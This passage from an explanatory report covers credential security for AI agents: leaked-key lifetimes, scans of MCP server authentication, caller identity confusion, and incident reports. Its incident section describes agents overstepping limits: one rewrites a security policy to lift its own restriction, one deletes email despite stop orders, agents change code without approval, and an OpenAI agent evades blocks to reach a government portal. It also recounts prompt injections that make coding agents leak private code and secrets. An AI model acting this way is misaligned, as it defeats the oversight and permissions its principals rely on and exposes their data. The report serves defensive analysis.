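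Some owners had a reason to do nothing. One had published a key on purpose because it could only add data to a single stream. Others wrongly believed their keys were similarly restricted. Owners of the most popular websites revoked keys less often than owners of moderately popular ones, and Demir and colleagues suggest that large sites may use the same credential in more places. That would fit GitGuardian's explanation about outages, but neither team tested it.

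Leaked keys may also differ from keys that never leak. People who publish a key by accident may be careless about replacing keys in general, which would make the counts overstate how long keys usually last. But people who leak a key often get a warning, and GitGuardian alone emailed 2.5 million warnings in 2025. Nobody will warn Fernhill about the keys Chloe left behind, so those could last longer than most leaked keys.

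### How much a short life helps

Suppose a credential lasts for a time L, and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment of its life. If the theft happens at time t, the credential has L − t left. The average over all possible moments is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A stolen one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a stolen 90-day key has 45 days, 2,160 times as long. A key that never expires works until somebody revokes it.

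Assuming that a key leaks at a random moment in its lifetime can underestimate how long a thief could use it. If a developer saves a new 90-day key in a public file on its first day, a thief has nearly all of the 90 days.

The average also matters less if the thief is fast. The chance that a stolen credential still works after a delay d is 1 − d/L, or zero once d exceeds L. CyberDesserts (2026), in *Compromised in 90 seconds*, measured such delays by leaving decoy AWS keys on a server set up to look like AI infrastructure. In six cases, somebody used a key between 30 and 105 seconds after an intruder first read it. A seventh took 37 minutes. If nobody revokes the credential, the chances are:

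| Delay before the thief uses it | One-hour token | 90-day key | Key with no expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 seconds | 97% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 37 minutes | 38% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 30 days | 0% | 67% | 100% |

A one-hour token protects well against someone who finds it in an old log, but very little against an automated thief who is already watching. Seven cases on one server are too few to establish a typical speed. Truffle Security saw large differences between websites when it published decoy keys. The one on GitHub drew 43 uses in an hour and the one on GitLab drew two, while nobody used the one on Bitbucket for 48 hours. Not every use is an attack. When a writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center did the same on GitHub, almost all the early tests came from a single company.

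Refresh tokens create another exception, because a thief who steals one can keep requesting new access tokens. Some authorization servers limit this by replacing the refresh token each time the client uses it. If someone uses the old token again, the server treats it as stolen and cancels the whole series. *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for such tokens, explains that the thief's access lasts until the rightful client's next refresh. For a busy agent, that may be within the hour. Alice's reporting agent runs only on Mondays, so a thief could have up to a week. An abandoned agent never refreshes its token, so the server would not detect the theft this way.

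A short credential lifetime also doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own valid token, since the agent can do so seconds after receiving a new one.

### Expiry, revocation, rotation and proof of possession

Suppose Chloe had saved her agent's configuration file, with the key for the stock system, in a public repository in March. Four protections might have helped, each in a different way:

| Protection | Effect on the leaked key | What it depends on |
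|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 90 days | It stops working in June | The stock system setting an end date |
| Revocation | It stops working when somebody cancels it | Somebody knowing about the leak |
| Rotation every 90 days | It stops working at the next replacement | Somebody moving the agent to a new key and cancelling the old one |
| Proof of possession | A copy of the credential is useless by itself | The thief not having the agent's private key |

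Expiry would have worked even though nobody else at Fernhill knew about the agent. But an agent that is still in use needs a way to get its next credential. If Chloe's file had held a permanent password for requesting one-hour tokens, the thief could have requested them too. A workload identity avoids this problem because it needs no permanent secret.

Revoking a leaked key is the fastest remedy once somebody knows about the leak. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, an automated check found a GitHub token and revoked it 12 seconds after a developer published it. That is sooner than any thief acted in the CyberDesserts test, but automatic revocation can also break whatever depends on the token. Deleting the file is not enough, because other people may already have copied it. GitHub says its own staff revoke or replace an exposed secret whenever possible before deciding whether to remove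 it from the project's history.

Rotation means replacing a credential, on a schedule or after a leak. It protects against a thief only if somebody cancels the old key, and it fails if the new key goes into the same public file. Truffle Security found that 5.9% of the repositories it studied had leaked a secret again after a fix. Regular rotation has a side benefit, since a team that replaces a key every 90 days has to know which programs use it.

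The usual proof-of-possession method for OAuth tokens is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. The software signs a short statement for each request, including the request's address and the time, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. If Chloe's file had contained such a token, a thief could not have signed the requests without the private key.

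DPoP works only with services that support it, and a plain API key has no such check. It also fails if the private key is in the same file as the token. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) therefore proposes keeping agents' private keys in secure hardware that does not release them. A malicious program on the same machine could still request a signature from the hardware, so the design has to check which program is making the request. An attacker who misleads the agent doesn't need to steal anything, because the agent will sign the unwanted request itself.

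## What scans of live tool servers show about access checks

A short-lived, well-protected credential is useless if the server doesn't require it. Anyone can test whether an MCP server on the public internet requires a credential by connecting without one and requesting the server's list of tools. Researchers have tested thousands of live servers this way, and others have searched the source code of published servers for missing checks.

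### How many servers let anyone in

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these scans for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidates, each with a different combination of address and port. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid answer. Two researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

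Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) required a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

These are counts of addresses, and one operator can have several. Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers and found that 387 were duplicates and 32 needed no authentication after all. Nobody has checked the open servers in the same way, so their share could be somewhat higher or lower.

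Zhou and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one was connected to a company's customer database, and anyone who found the server could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake.

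Whether a server asks for a login also depends on where it runs. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from two public directories, the official MCP registry and Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers for developers. Only 76 accepted a connection:

| Where the server runs | Login required | Open | Connection failed later |
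|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery (56) | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Elsewhere (20) | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Smithery puts an OAuth login in front of every server it hosts, so its customers get the check without building it. The sample is small, and Sohail notes that developers who choose Smithery may also be more careful about security. But a scan's findings depend heavily on its sources. A scan of only Smithery's directory would have found no open servers, while 35% of the servers in the official registry were open.

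### Rules that came late and stayed optional

Some developers built their servers before the Model Context Protocol specification had any rules about logins. The first version, dated 5 November 2024, had none. The version dated 26 March 2025 added the first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, according to the project's changelog.

Each revision since has changed the rules. The 18 June 2025 revision classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the server they want a token for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain a token meant for another one (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 25 November 2025 revision improved how clients find the right authorization server and let servers ask for further scopes during use (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

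The latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, sets stricter rules for clients. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), if a reply identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that identity before redeeming an authorization code. The client must also keep credentials issued by different authorization servers separate.

The same revision starts to retire dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with an authorization server on the spot. MCP had relied on it because a server's operator cannot know in advance which agent programs will connect. The preferred method is now for the program to point to a web document that describes it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Self-registration still works, and the project's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

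None of these revisions requires a server to have a login. Authorization has been marked "OPTIONAL" in the Model Context Protocol since March 2025. The OAuth rules apply only to servers that choose to support authorization, and even those only "should" follow them, although Sohail writes that the June 2025 revision made OAuth mandatory for hosted servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as inconsistent adoption, with many operators implementing only part of the scheme.

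Defaults also affect whether servers check access. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), developers first designed MCP for servers on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps other machines out. Networked servers came later, and the usual command for starting a new project still creates a networked server without a login. Padilla compares this to Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that once accepted network connections without a password by default.

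### Flaws behind the OAuth login

A server can use OAuth and still implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test their 2,428 OAuth servers for this, but registering a test program by hand with each operator would have taken too long, so they considered only the 1,118 that advertised self-registration. They were left with 119 after removing duplicates, servers that needed no login, 207 that failed during the test, 316 behind strict company access controls and a few others.

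All 119 had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335. They group the types into four classes:

| Class of flaw | Servers affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-registration | 115 | The authorization server accepts unknown programs, or return addresses, without checking them |
| Programs on users' machines | 102 | The server omits protections that these programs need because they cannot keep a permanent secret |
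| Second sign-in | 18 | The MCP server signs the user in to another service and loses a protection between the two steps |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | 34 | For example, the server checks return addresses loosely or accepts an authorization code twice |

The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a program with any return address. Suppose the sign-in service for Fernhill's MCP server had this flaw. An outsider could register a program under a familiar name, with a return address they controlled, and send Alice a link to the genuine sign-in page. If she approved the request, the service would send the authorization code to the outsider, who could exchange it for a token and use the MCP server as Alice.

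Alice might notice if the page showed where the code was going, but 72 of the servers did not display the return address. The hashed secret in the OAuth grant would not protect her, because the outsider started the grant and knows the secret. The secret protects only against someone who intercepts a code, and 81 servers weakened that protection by accepting requests that had no hash or sent the secret unhashed.

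These attacks need a user who clicks and approves, so a flawed login is still much better than none. Zhou and colleagues stopped before taking over any real account and reported the flaws to the operators. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

The testers could examine only servers with self-registration, where the most common flaw occurs, and had to leave out those with the strictest access controls, so the result does not show that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed. High rates of flaws also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers had left at least one known threat unaddressed.

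### One caller's approval, another caller's request

Even a sound login can fail if the server forgets whose login it was. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. At Fernhill it could happen like this:

1. Alice's reporting agent asks the MCP server for last week's orders. The server has no access to the sales system yet, so it sends Alice to the sign-in page.
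2. Alice approves. The MCP server receives a token for the sales system and keeps it, so that she will not have to sign in again.
3. A warehouse trainee, whose own account cannot read orders, connects another agent to the same MCP server and calls the tool that lists orders.
4. The server still has a valid token. It does not check who is calling, and sends the request to the sales system with Alice's token.
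5. The sales system checks the token, returns the orders and writes `alice` in its log.

The MCP server has become a confused deputy, even though the trainee has not stolen a credential or tricked anyone. The sales system cannot distinguish the trainee's request from one by Alice's agent.

Huang and colleagues trace the fault to the way agents work. An ordinary web application identifies the user from their session. An MCP server receives its requests from a language model, which may keep no record of the user and cannot be trusted to pass on the user's identity. Developers therefore ask for approval once and store the result. The specification allows this but does not define who a stored approval should cover.

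To measure how common the fault is, Huang and colleagues collected the code of 6,137 servers from two existing datasets. Their software finds the point where a tool call enters the program, follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and looks for a check that applies to the current caller. When the code alone was inconclusive, they ran the server and tried the call. In a sample of 100 projects, the software detected more than 90% of authorization checks and had a false positive rate below 5%.

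The paper lists 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure and 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, the insecure share would be 53%.

The breakdown also shows that the stored approval in Alice's case accounts for only a small part of the total:

| Fault in the code | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check at all | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
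| Checks while running, but partial or based on shared memory | 1,639 |

These counts add up to more than 2,846 because some servers have more than one fault. The last group is hard to interpret because it combines servers that confuse one caller with another and servers that check some tools but not others. The 46.4% therefore measures weak authorization in general. The number of servers with caller identity confusion in the strict sense is between 242 and the sum of the last two rows.

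Popular projects were no more secure. Of the 66 servers in the breakdown with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 23 were secure. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Developers had already received reports about two of them.

A fault in the code matters only if a second caller can reach the server. Many of these servers probably run on one person's laptop and communicate with a single program. Alice's approval is safe on a server that only her agent can contact. It becomes a problem when a colleague moves the same code to a shared machine, and the code contains no warning about this.

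The July 2026 revision removes the protocol's sessions, but the fault remains. Each request now stands alone, and clients should state their name and version every time. But a program chooses its own name, so the name can't be used to verify the caller, and a server can still keep Alice's token in memory.

### Servers that disappear within three days

Padilla, an independent researcher, scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026. He gathered addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 different servers. He tested 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

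The 91.8% covers all servers without OAuth, including any that ask for an API key or a fixed token, although Padilla calls the whole group "unauthenticated" in one passage. In his run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) required no credential at all. The 91.8% is also higher because Padilla's software excluded from the test any server that answered the first message with a login error, and those servers were the most likely to use OAuth.

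Padilla's other main result is that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July no longer answered when he scanned again on 24 July. The earlier scans fit this pattern. At most 212 different servers answered across the 15 and 18 July scans, and his totals imply that 151 of those did not answer in either later scan.

Some of the missing servers may have come back. Padilla mentions developers' laptops that go offline and hosting services that restart, and a scan cannot distinguish these from permanent shutdowns. Servers inside a company may also stay online more consistently than the experiments that fill public hosting platforms. But 103 of the 179 addresses listed in Sohail's directories also did not accept a connection.

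A list that Padilla made on 21 July would have had 193 dead entries three days later, but would have missed only 25 of the 296 servers he found then. An inventory of addresses therefore fills up with servers that no longer exist, and staff who spend their time chasing those may overlook the few new ones. A server can also return at a different address with the same fault, and the old entry won't help staff recognise it.

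The server's credentials can still work after it goes offline. If Chloe's trial had used an MCP server that stopped responding in June, an inventory based on addresses would have listed the case as closed while her keys still worked. It would be safer to record each credential when it is issued, along with its owner and the program that uses it, and to close the entry only when the credential stops working. Scans could then look for unrecorded servers.

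### Why the OAuth share ranges from 8.5% to 30%

A widely quoted figure for OAuth is much lower than the one in the scan by Zhou and colleagues. It comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), an analysis for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents. Skverer collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to install and use the software. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the "5,200 servers" in the title is too high.

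According to the analysis, 53% of the servers used static API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and 26.4% mentioned credentials whose type the model could not identify. Skverer concedes that the model had trouble with some of the questions. If all the unidentified credentials were OAuth, OAuth's share would be 35%, so they alone could account for the gap.

But the two studies also counted different things. Skverer counted the credentials a server needs to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues counted what a server requires from its callers. For example, Fernhill's MCP server could require OAuth from Alice's agent and then log in to the sales system with an API key. Zhou and colleagues would put that server under OAuth, and Skverer would put it under static keys. Both would be right, because MCP forbids a server to pass on its caller's token, so the server needs a separate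 credential for the sales system.

| Study | What it examined | Whose credential it counted | OAuth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files of published code | The server's own | 8.5% |
| Padilla | Live servers that answered without a login error | The caller's | 8.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers listed by two search engines | The caller's | 30.45% |

An MCP server's developer often cannot choose which type of credential the server uses. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many tools need an API key because the services behind them do not support OAuth. Adding OAuth to the MCP specification could not change what those services support.

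The populations differ as well. A repository may contain code that nobody runs, or code that thousands run on their own laptops, where callers need no login. An operator chose to put each live server on the internet, and sometimes a hosting company added a login. Skverer's data also date from October 2025, seven months before the paper by Zhou and colleagues. The two figures therefore do not show that OAuth use rose from 8.5% to 30%, and the near-match between Skverer and Padilla is a coincidence.

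### What an outside scan cannot reach

Some open servers do not need a login because they have nothing to protect, such as those that offer weather forecasts or search public documentation. The 40.55% figure measures only missing logins. The share of open servers that expose something valuable is unknown, and it cannot be estimated from the one customer database Zhou and colleagues describe because they do not say how many open servers they examined by hand.

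Even a demonstration server that holds no data can be dangerous, because an intruder could take over the host machine through a tool that runs commands on it. Padilla counted 687 such tools on the 640 servers he studied, judging by their names and descriptions, and he reports that they had no access controls. For ethical reasons he sent only harmless test commands, so he did not establish how many of the tools an attacker could exploit.

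All of these scans largely miss the servers that matter most to a company like Fernhill. Search engines cannot index a server behind a firewall, and Sohail could not include private registries. Padilla adds that most MCP servers may run on users' own machines, where no outsider can contact them.

Internal servers may be better or worse protected than public ones. A company with a security team may require a login everywhere, but a developer who believes only colleagues can reach a server has less reason to add a login. This seems to be what happened with the customer database.

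A scan without credentials also reveals least about the servers that require a login. Sohail could not list the tools of the 63 servers that required one, and caller identity confusion can't be detected until two different users have tried the same server. Fernhill's IT staff could test for it by signing in to the company's MCP server with Alice's account, requesting the orders, and then sending the same request from the trainee's account.

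## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe what people and agents did with their access, whereas an open server or a leaked key that still works shows only that an outsider could get in. In some cases a thief used credentials meant for an agent or its owner, and in others the agent used its own access to do something nobody had asked for. The reports vary widely in quality. Google and Salesloft published dates and network addresses for one theft, while the story of an agent that rewrote a company's security policy comes from a conference speaker who did not name the company.

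### Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent

The sales software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connections used OAuth tokens, as Alice's reporting agent does, but Drift's cloud environment held many companies' tokens.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, together give this sequence:

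1. Between March and June 2025 an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment on AWS and took customers' OAuth tokens.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
4. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens there.

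Larsen and colleagues work for Google, which owns Mandiant, the firm Salesloft later hired to investigate. They reproduce some of the intruder's queries, which first counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and then fetched records, including up to 10,000 support cases in one query. The intruder afterwards searched the copied data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose of the theft was to find these credentials. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

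Salesloft first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

None of this involved the language model. A thief could have done the same with tokens from a calendar plug-in, so the case is evidence more about long-lived credentials and the suppliers that store them for many companies than about agents.

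Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have helped much, because the intruder also had refresh tokens. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens by replacing its own client keys. But customers who had connected Drift to another service with an API key had to revoke the key at that service themselves, which they could do only if they knew it existed.

The receiving services could also have checked where requests came from. Clari/Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of IP addresses. Google listed 20 addresses used by the intruder, 18 of which belong to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those requests, unless the intruder had sent them through Drift's servers.

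At the security company Sophos (2025), retiring an unused agent protected one part of the business from the Drift data theft, and giving the agent less access protected the other. Its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the theft. Sophos itself still used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, and Salesforce confirmed that Sophos was not affected. Sophos had reason to reassure its own customers, but it also listed a supplier that had not yet confirmed its status.

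Some of the causes are still unclear. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or reached the tokens in AWS. Mandiant later reported, in a summary published by Salesloft, that the intruder used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub and copied secrets from its software settings. Those secrets may have given the intruder access to AWS, although Mandiant did not say so in the summary. Salesloft has since stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub.

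### Keys on developers' machines

Ganesan, an independent researcher, supports his secure-hardware proposal with five incidents from 2025 and 2026. He chose them to illustrate different kinds of failure, so they are not a representative sample.

The best-quantified incident involves Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. In 2025 somebody published malicious versions of it, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code also used AI command-line tools already installed on the machines to search for secrets. These tools inherited the developer's own access to the machine.

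The AI tools made the search easier, but the malware probably could have searched the files without them, because any program on the machine could read the keys. Restricting only the agents would therefore probably not have stopped the theft. Keys that expired within hours would have been less useful to anyone who tried them later, and keys with narrower permissions would have opened fewer systems. A company with an inventory of the keys on each machine could have cancelled them sooner, though the inventory would not have prevented the theft.

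Ganesan's table also includes Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It used the tokens to add itself to packages that its victims maintained, which spread it to more developers. The attack worked because the tokens were long-lived and usable from any machine. Ganesan does not mention an AI agent in the summary, but agents that publish packages often use the same kind of token.

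An agent can also collect keys in one place, where a thief can find them. VentureBeat (2026) reports that in February a seller on a criminal forum offered access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. The selling point was the executive's personal AI assistant, which had stored a production database and keys for the messaging service Telegram and the trading service Trading 212 in unencrypted text files. A researcher at Cato Networks, a security vendor, found the advertisement. The seller had a reason to exaggerate, and VentureBeat does not report that anyone checked the files.

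### A public issue and private code

In another of Ganesan's cases, an attacker exploited a coding agent's access without stealing its token. The agent connected to GitHub through an MCP server, using one token that covered every repository its user could access. The attacker posted an issue (a public bug report) in one of the public repositories. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions in it and published the contents of private repositories in a public pull request (a proposed code change).

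This is an example of the confused deputy problem, and it shows the third gap, the missing check between login and action. GitHub received valid requests made with a valid token. A shorter key life would not have helped because the agent was using its own live credential, and neither would a perfect inventory. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the private code out of reach, whatever instructions the issue contained.

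In 2026 a similar attack, called Comment and Control, put malicious instructions in the title of a pull request. Several coding agents running in automated build systems followed them and leaked secrets that the build systems had placed in the agents' environment. The remedy is to keep secrets out of that environment, since one leak is enough for an attacker to get them all.

Ganesan does not separate attacks on real victims from demonstrations by researchers, and names no victim in either case. The two cases show that the attacks work, but not that anyone has lost private code to them.

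### What happened at Meta

The best-known incident, at Meta, is also one of the least documented. In March 2026 the company confirmed to the news site The Information that an AI agent had acted without approval and exposed company and user data to employees who were not authorized to see it. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data. VentureBeat retold the incident as an identity failure in which the agent had valid credentials, stayed within its permissions and passed every identity check.

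VentureBeat infers that the agent had valid credentials the whole time. The article introduces this with "the available evidence suggests" and acknowledges that nobody has published a forensic account. A few paragraphs later it states the inference as fact, and by the end it says the incident "proved" that such failures happen.

The facts that Meta confirmed would also fit a different sequence. An agent could have posted wrong technical advice without asking its user first, and an employee could have followed it and changed the permissions on the data. In that case, the agent would have needed only the right to post a message, and the employee would have opened the data using their own credentials.

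The remedy depends on which sequence of events is right. If the agent changed the permissions, Meta could have withheld that right or required a person to approve the change. If an employee changed them on bad advice, narrowing the agent's access would have helped only if it stopped the agent from posting. Requiring a second person to review any change that gives more staff access to user data would have helped in either case. Without Meta's logs, the incident is weak evidence about agents' credentials, but it shows that an agent's unapproved action can lead to a data exposure.

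VentureBeat also recounts a story from Summer Yue, who directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, Yue wrote on social media that she had asked an agent called OpenClaw to review her email and check with her before acting. It began deleting messages. Her three orders to stop had no effect, so she hurried to another device to halt it. VentureBeat could not independently verify the story.

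Yue's explanation was that the agent's software had condensed its earlier text and dropped her safety instruction. This is task drift caused by a lost instruction. She had given the agent access to the inbox, and her rule existed only as text in the model's context. If the mail service had let the agent read messages but not delete them, that limit would have remained after the text was lost. So would a confirmation step in the mail software, outside the model's control.

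### The agent that removed its own restriction

George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described two further cases in a speech at the RSA security conference in March 2026. Both happened at unnamed companies among the 50 largest in the United States.

In one incident, a chief executive's AI agent was trying to fix a problem but lacked the permissions to do so. According to VentureBeat's report of a speech, the agent rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Every identity check succeeded, and the company discovered the change by accident.

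The agent could not make the fix, but it could edit the policy that prevented it, so the restriction offered little protection. VentureBeat does not explain how the agent got permission to edit the policy. The agent may have inherited it from the chief executive's account, or it may have had its own account with too many permissions.

Fernhill could make the same mistake. Suppose an agent may not pay invoices above £500 but has write access to the settings file that contains the limit. Least privilege would mean restricting access to the file as well as limiting payments. A rule that no agent may change its own permissions would be easier to enforce than a general check of intent, because there are few sensitive files and settings, and administrators know which they are.

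In the second case, about 100 agents worked together through Slack. One found a fault in some code and posted about it, and the twelfth agent changed the code. Nobody had approved the change, and the team learned of it afterwards.

VentureBeat uses this case to illustrate the fourth gap, the lack of verification between agents. But the report does not suggest that any agent gave a false identity or that an outsider was involved. Agent 12 could have verified the first agent's identity and still made the change. The missing control was a requirement that a person approve changes before they take effect, which many software teams already have for code their members write.

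CrowdStrike sells software that records what agents do on a computer, so both stories suit its business. The companies are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check either story. VentureBeat later called the policy change "catastrophic", but neither of its articles describes any damage. Neither article reports whether the code change was wrong.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Many more official documents cover the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website, but the accounts still conflict. OpenAI's research staff had asked an internal agent to look into public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, and gained access to public and non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal. It also wrote files to the server. The government believed that no personal information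 was involved, though the investigation was still under way.

The agent had an internet connection but no account on the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. According to the email, the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, "without a private account or password". The model read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

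Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, questions whether this was a hack. Archived copies of the site's code show that it sent visitors to a guest address that needed no login. The portal had required no login for over a decade, and the March 2025 upgrade that added a login page also turned on guest access. Martin suggests that the internal file names may have come from the published code, and that the files written to the server may have been the temporary chart images that the portal produced for any visitor.

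OpenAI's email undermines the last suggestion, because it describes a test file that the agent made and read back. The agent may also have used both guest access and a flaw in the server, entering as a guest and then making the server do something its owners never intended. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the site had a vulnerability. When Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which would help establish how much of its access was open to everyone.

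The accounts also disagree about whether the model accessed credentials. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had, but iTnews ran the headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*. If iTnews is right, Services Australia would have had to replace those credentials, as Salesloft's customers did.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. The case therefore shows task drift without a valid login. Services Australia could not have prevented it by keeping an inventory of its own agents or shortening key lifetimes, because the agent belonged to another company and used no key. The agency could have repaired the server or limited guest access to the public reports.

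The agent only needed to read pages to look up spending figures, so OpenAI's software could also have refused any request that created a file on someone else's server. Or it could have stopped the agent after several refusals and asked a person what to do. Both measures check the agent's actions without having to work out its intentions, but they could still miss a harmful request that looks like an ordinary search.

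### Which control would have changed the outcome

None of the investigators tested what would have happened with different controls. The entries below are inferences from the published accounts. The Meta case appears twice because its facts are in doubt.

| Case | Inventory | Shorter key life | Narrower scope | Check on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens | Yes, where the customer no longer used Drift | Only if refresh tokens expired too | Yes, where Drift did not need Salesforce | Probably, because the exports were large and came from unfamiliar addresses |
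| Nx malware | Faster cleanup only | Less time to use the keys | Fewer systems exposed | Little, because the malware could search by itself |
| GitHub issue | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Meta, if the agent exposed the data | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Meta, if an employee followed bad advice | No | No | Only if the agent could not post | Yes, on the employee's change |
| Yue's inbox | No | No | Yes, without the right to delete | Yes, if the mail software required confirmation |
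| Security policy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slack agents | No | No | Yes, without the right to change live code | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | No | Yes, if OpenAI had limited the agent to reading | Probably |

Keeping an inventory of agents and limiting how long their keys last help mainly against theft. These measures do little when an agent misuses access it is supposed to have, because its owner already knows about it and its credential is meant to be valid. Companies that start with discovery tools and key replacement, because those are the easiest products to buy, would have had some protection in the Drift case and almost none in the security policy case.

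Narrower access would have helped in most of the cases, but choosing it in advance is harder than it looks in the table, because unnecessary permissions are easier to identify after they have caused damage. Yue may have wanted the agent to delete some messages once she had agreed, and a developer who works on several repositories may want an agent that can read them all. Permission to edit the security policy is a clearer example of unnecessary access, since few tasks require an agent to change the rules that apply to it.

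The last column assumes that the check gives the right answer. That is plausible for a simple rule, such as blocking the use of Drift's tokens from unfamiliar addresses or asking Yue before a deletion. For the GitHub issue, the check would have to detect that publishing private code was not part of the user's task, even though coding agents normally read code and open pull requests.

### Incidents that nobody reports

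These cases don't show how common incidents are. Google put the number of affected organisations at 700, but there is no matching count of Drift customers who were unaffected. Nobody knows how many agents can edit a security policy but have never done so. Surveys suggest that incidents are common, with between a third and two-thirds of companies reporting one, depending on the question. If those answers are even roughly right, the public cases are a very small part of the total.

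The published cases probably also underrepresent unwanted actions taken with valid access, relative to theft. Theft leaves traces that investigators know how to find. In the Drift case, the intruder deleted records of the queries, but the logs survived, as did strange addresses and the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". An agent that takes an unwanted action under its usual account leaves a normal log entry. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, told VentureBeat that most default logs do not distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. CrowdStrike sells a remedy for this, but Fernhill has the same problem when its agent runs under Alice's account.

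Discovery can also be slow. According to documents that Information Age describes, the agent reached the Medicare portal on the morning of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It notified Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it.

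Outsiders found signs of other cases first. Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used public records of web activity to identify agents that had probed an Australian health institute, a university library in New Mexico and the site Data USA in May and June. Transluce linked the agents to OpenAI and said they had used real attack techniques during ordinary searches for data. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing, and that it expected the review to take months. Transluce could see the activity because it took place on the open web, so outsiders could not use the same method to find an agent that had misused a company's internal payroll system.

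The companies that report incidents have interests as well. Google and CrowdStrike sell security services, and a company that loses data has reasons to publish as little as the law allows. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia plans to require AI companies to report hacks. The rule could reveal more cases like the Medicare one, but it might not apply if an agent at Fernhill, which doesn't make AI, emailed the customer list to the wrong person.

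## What controlled experiments show about overreach and trust between agents

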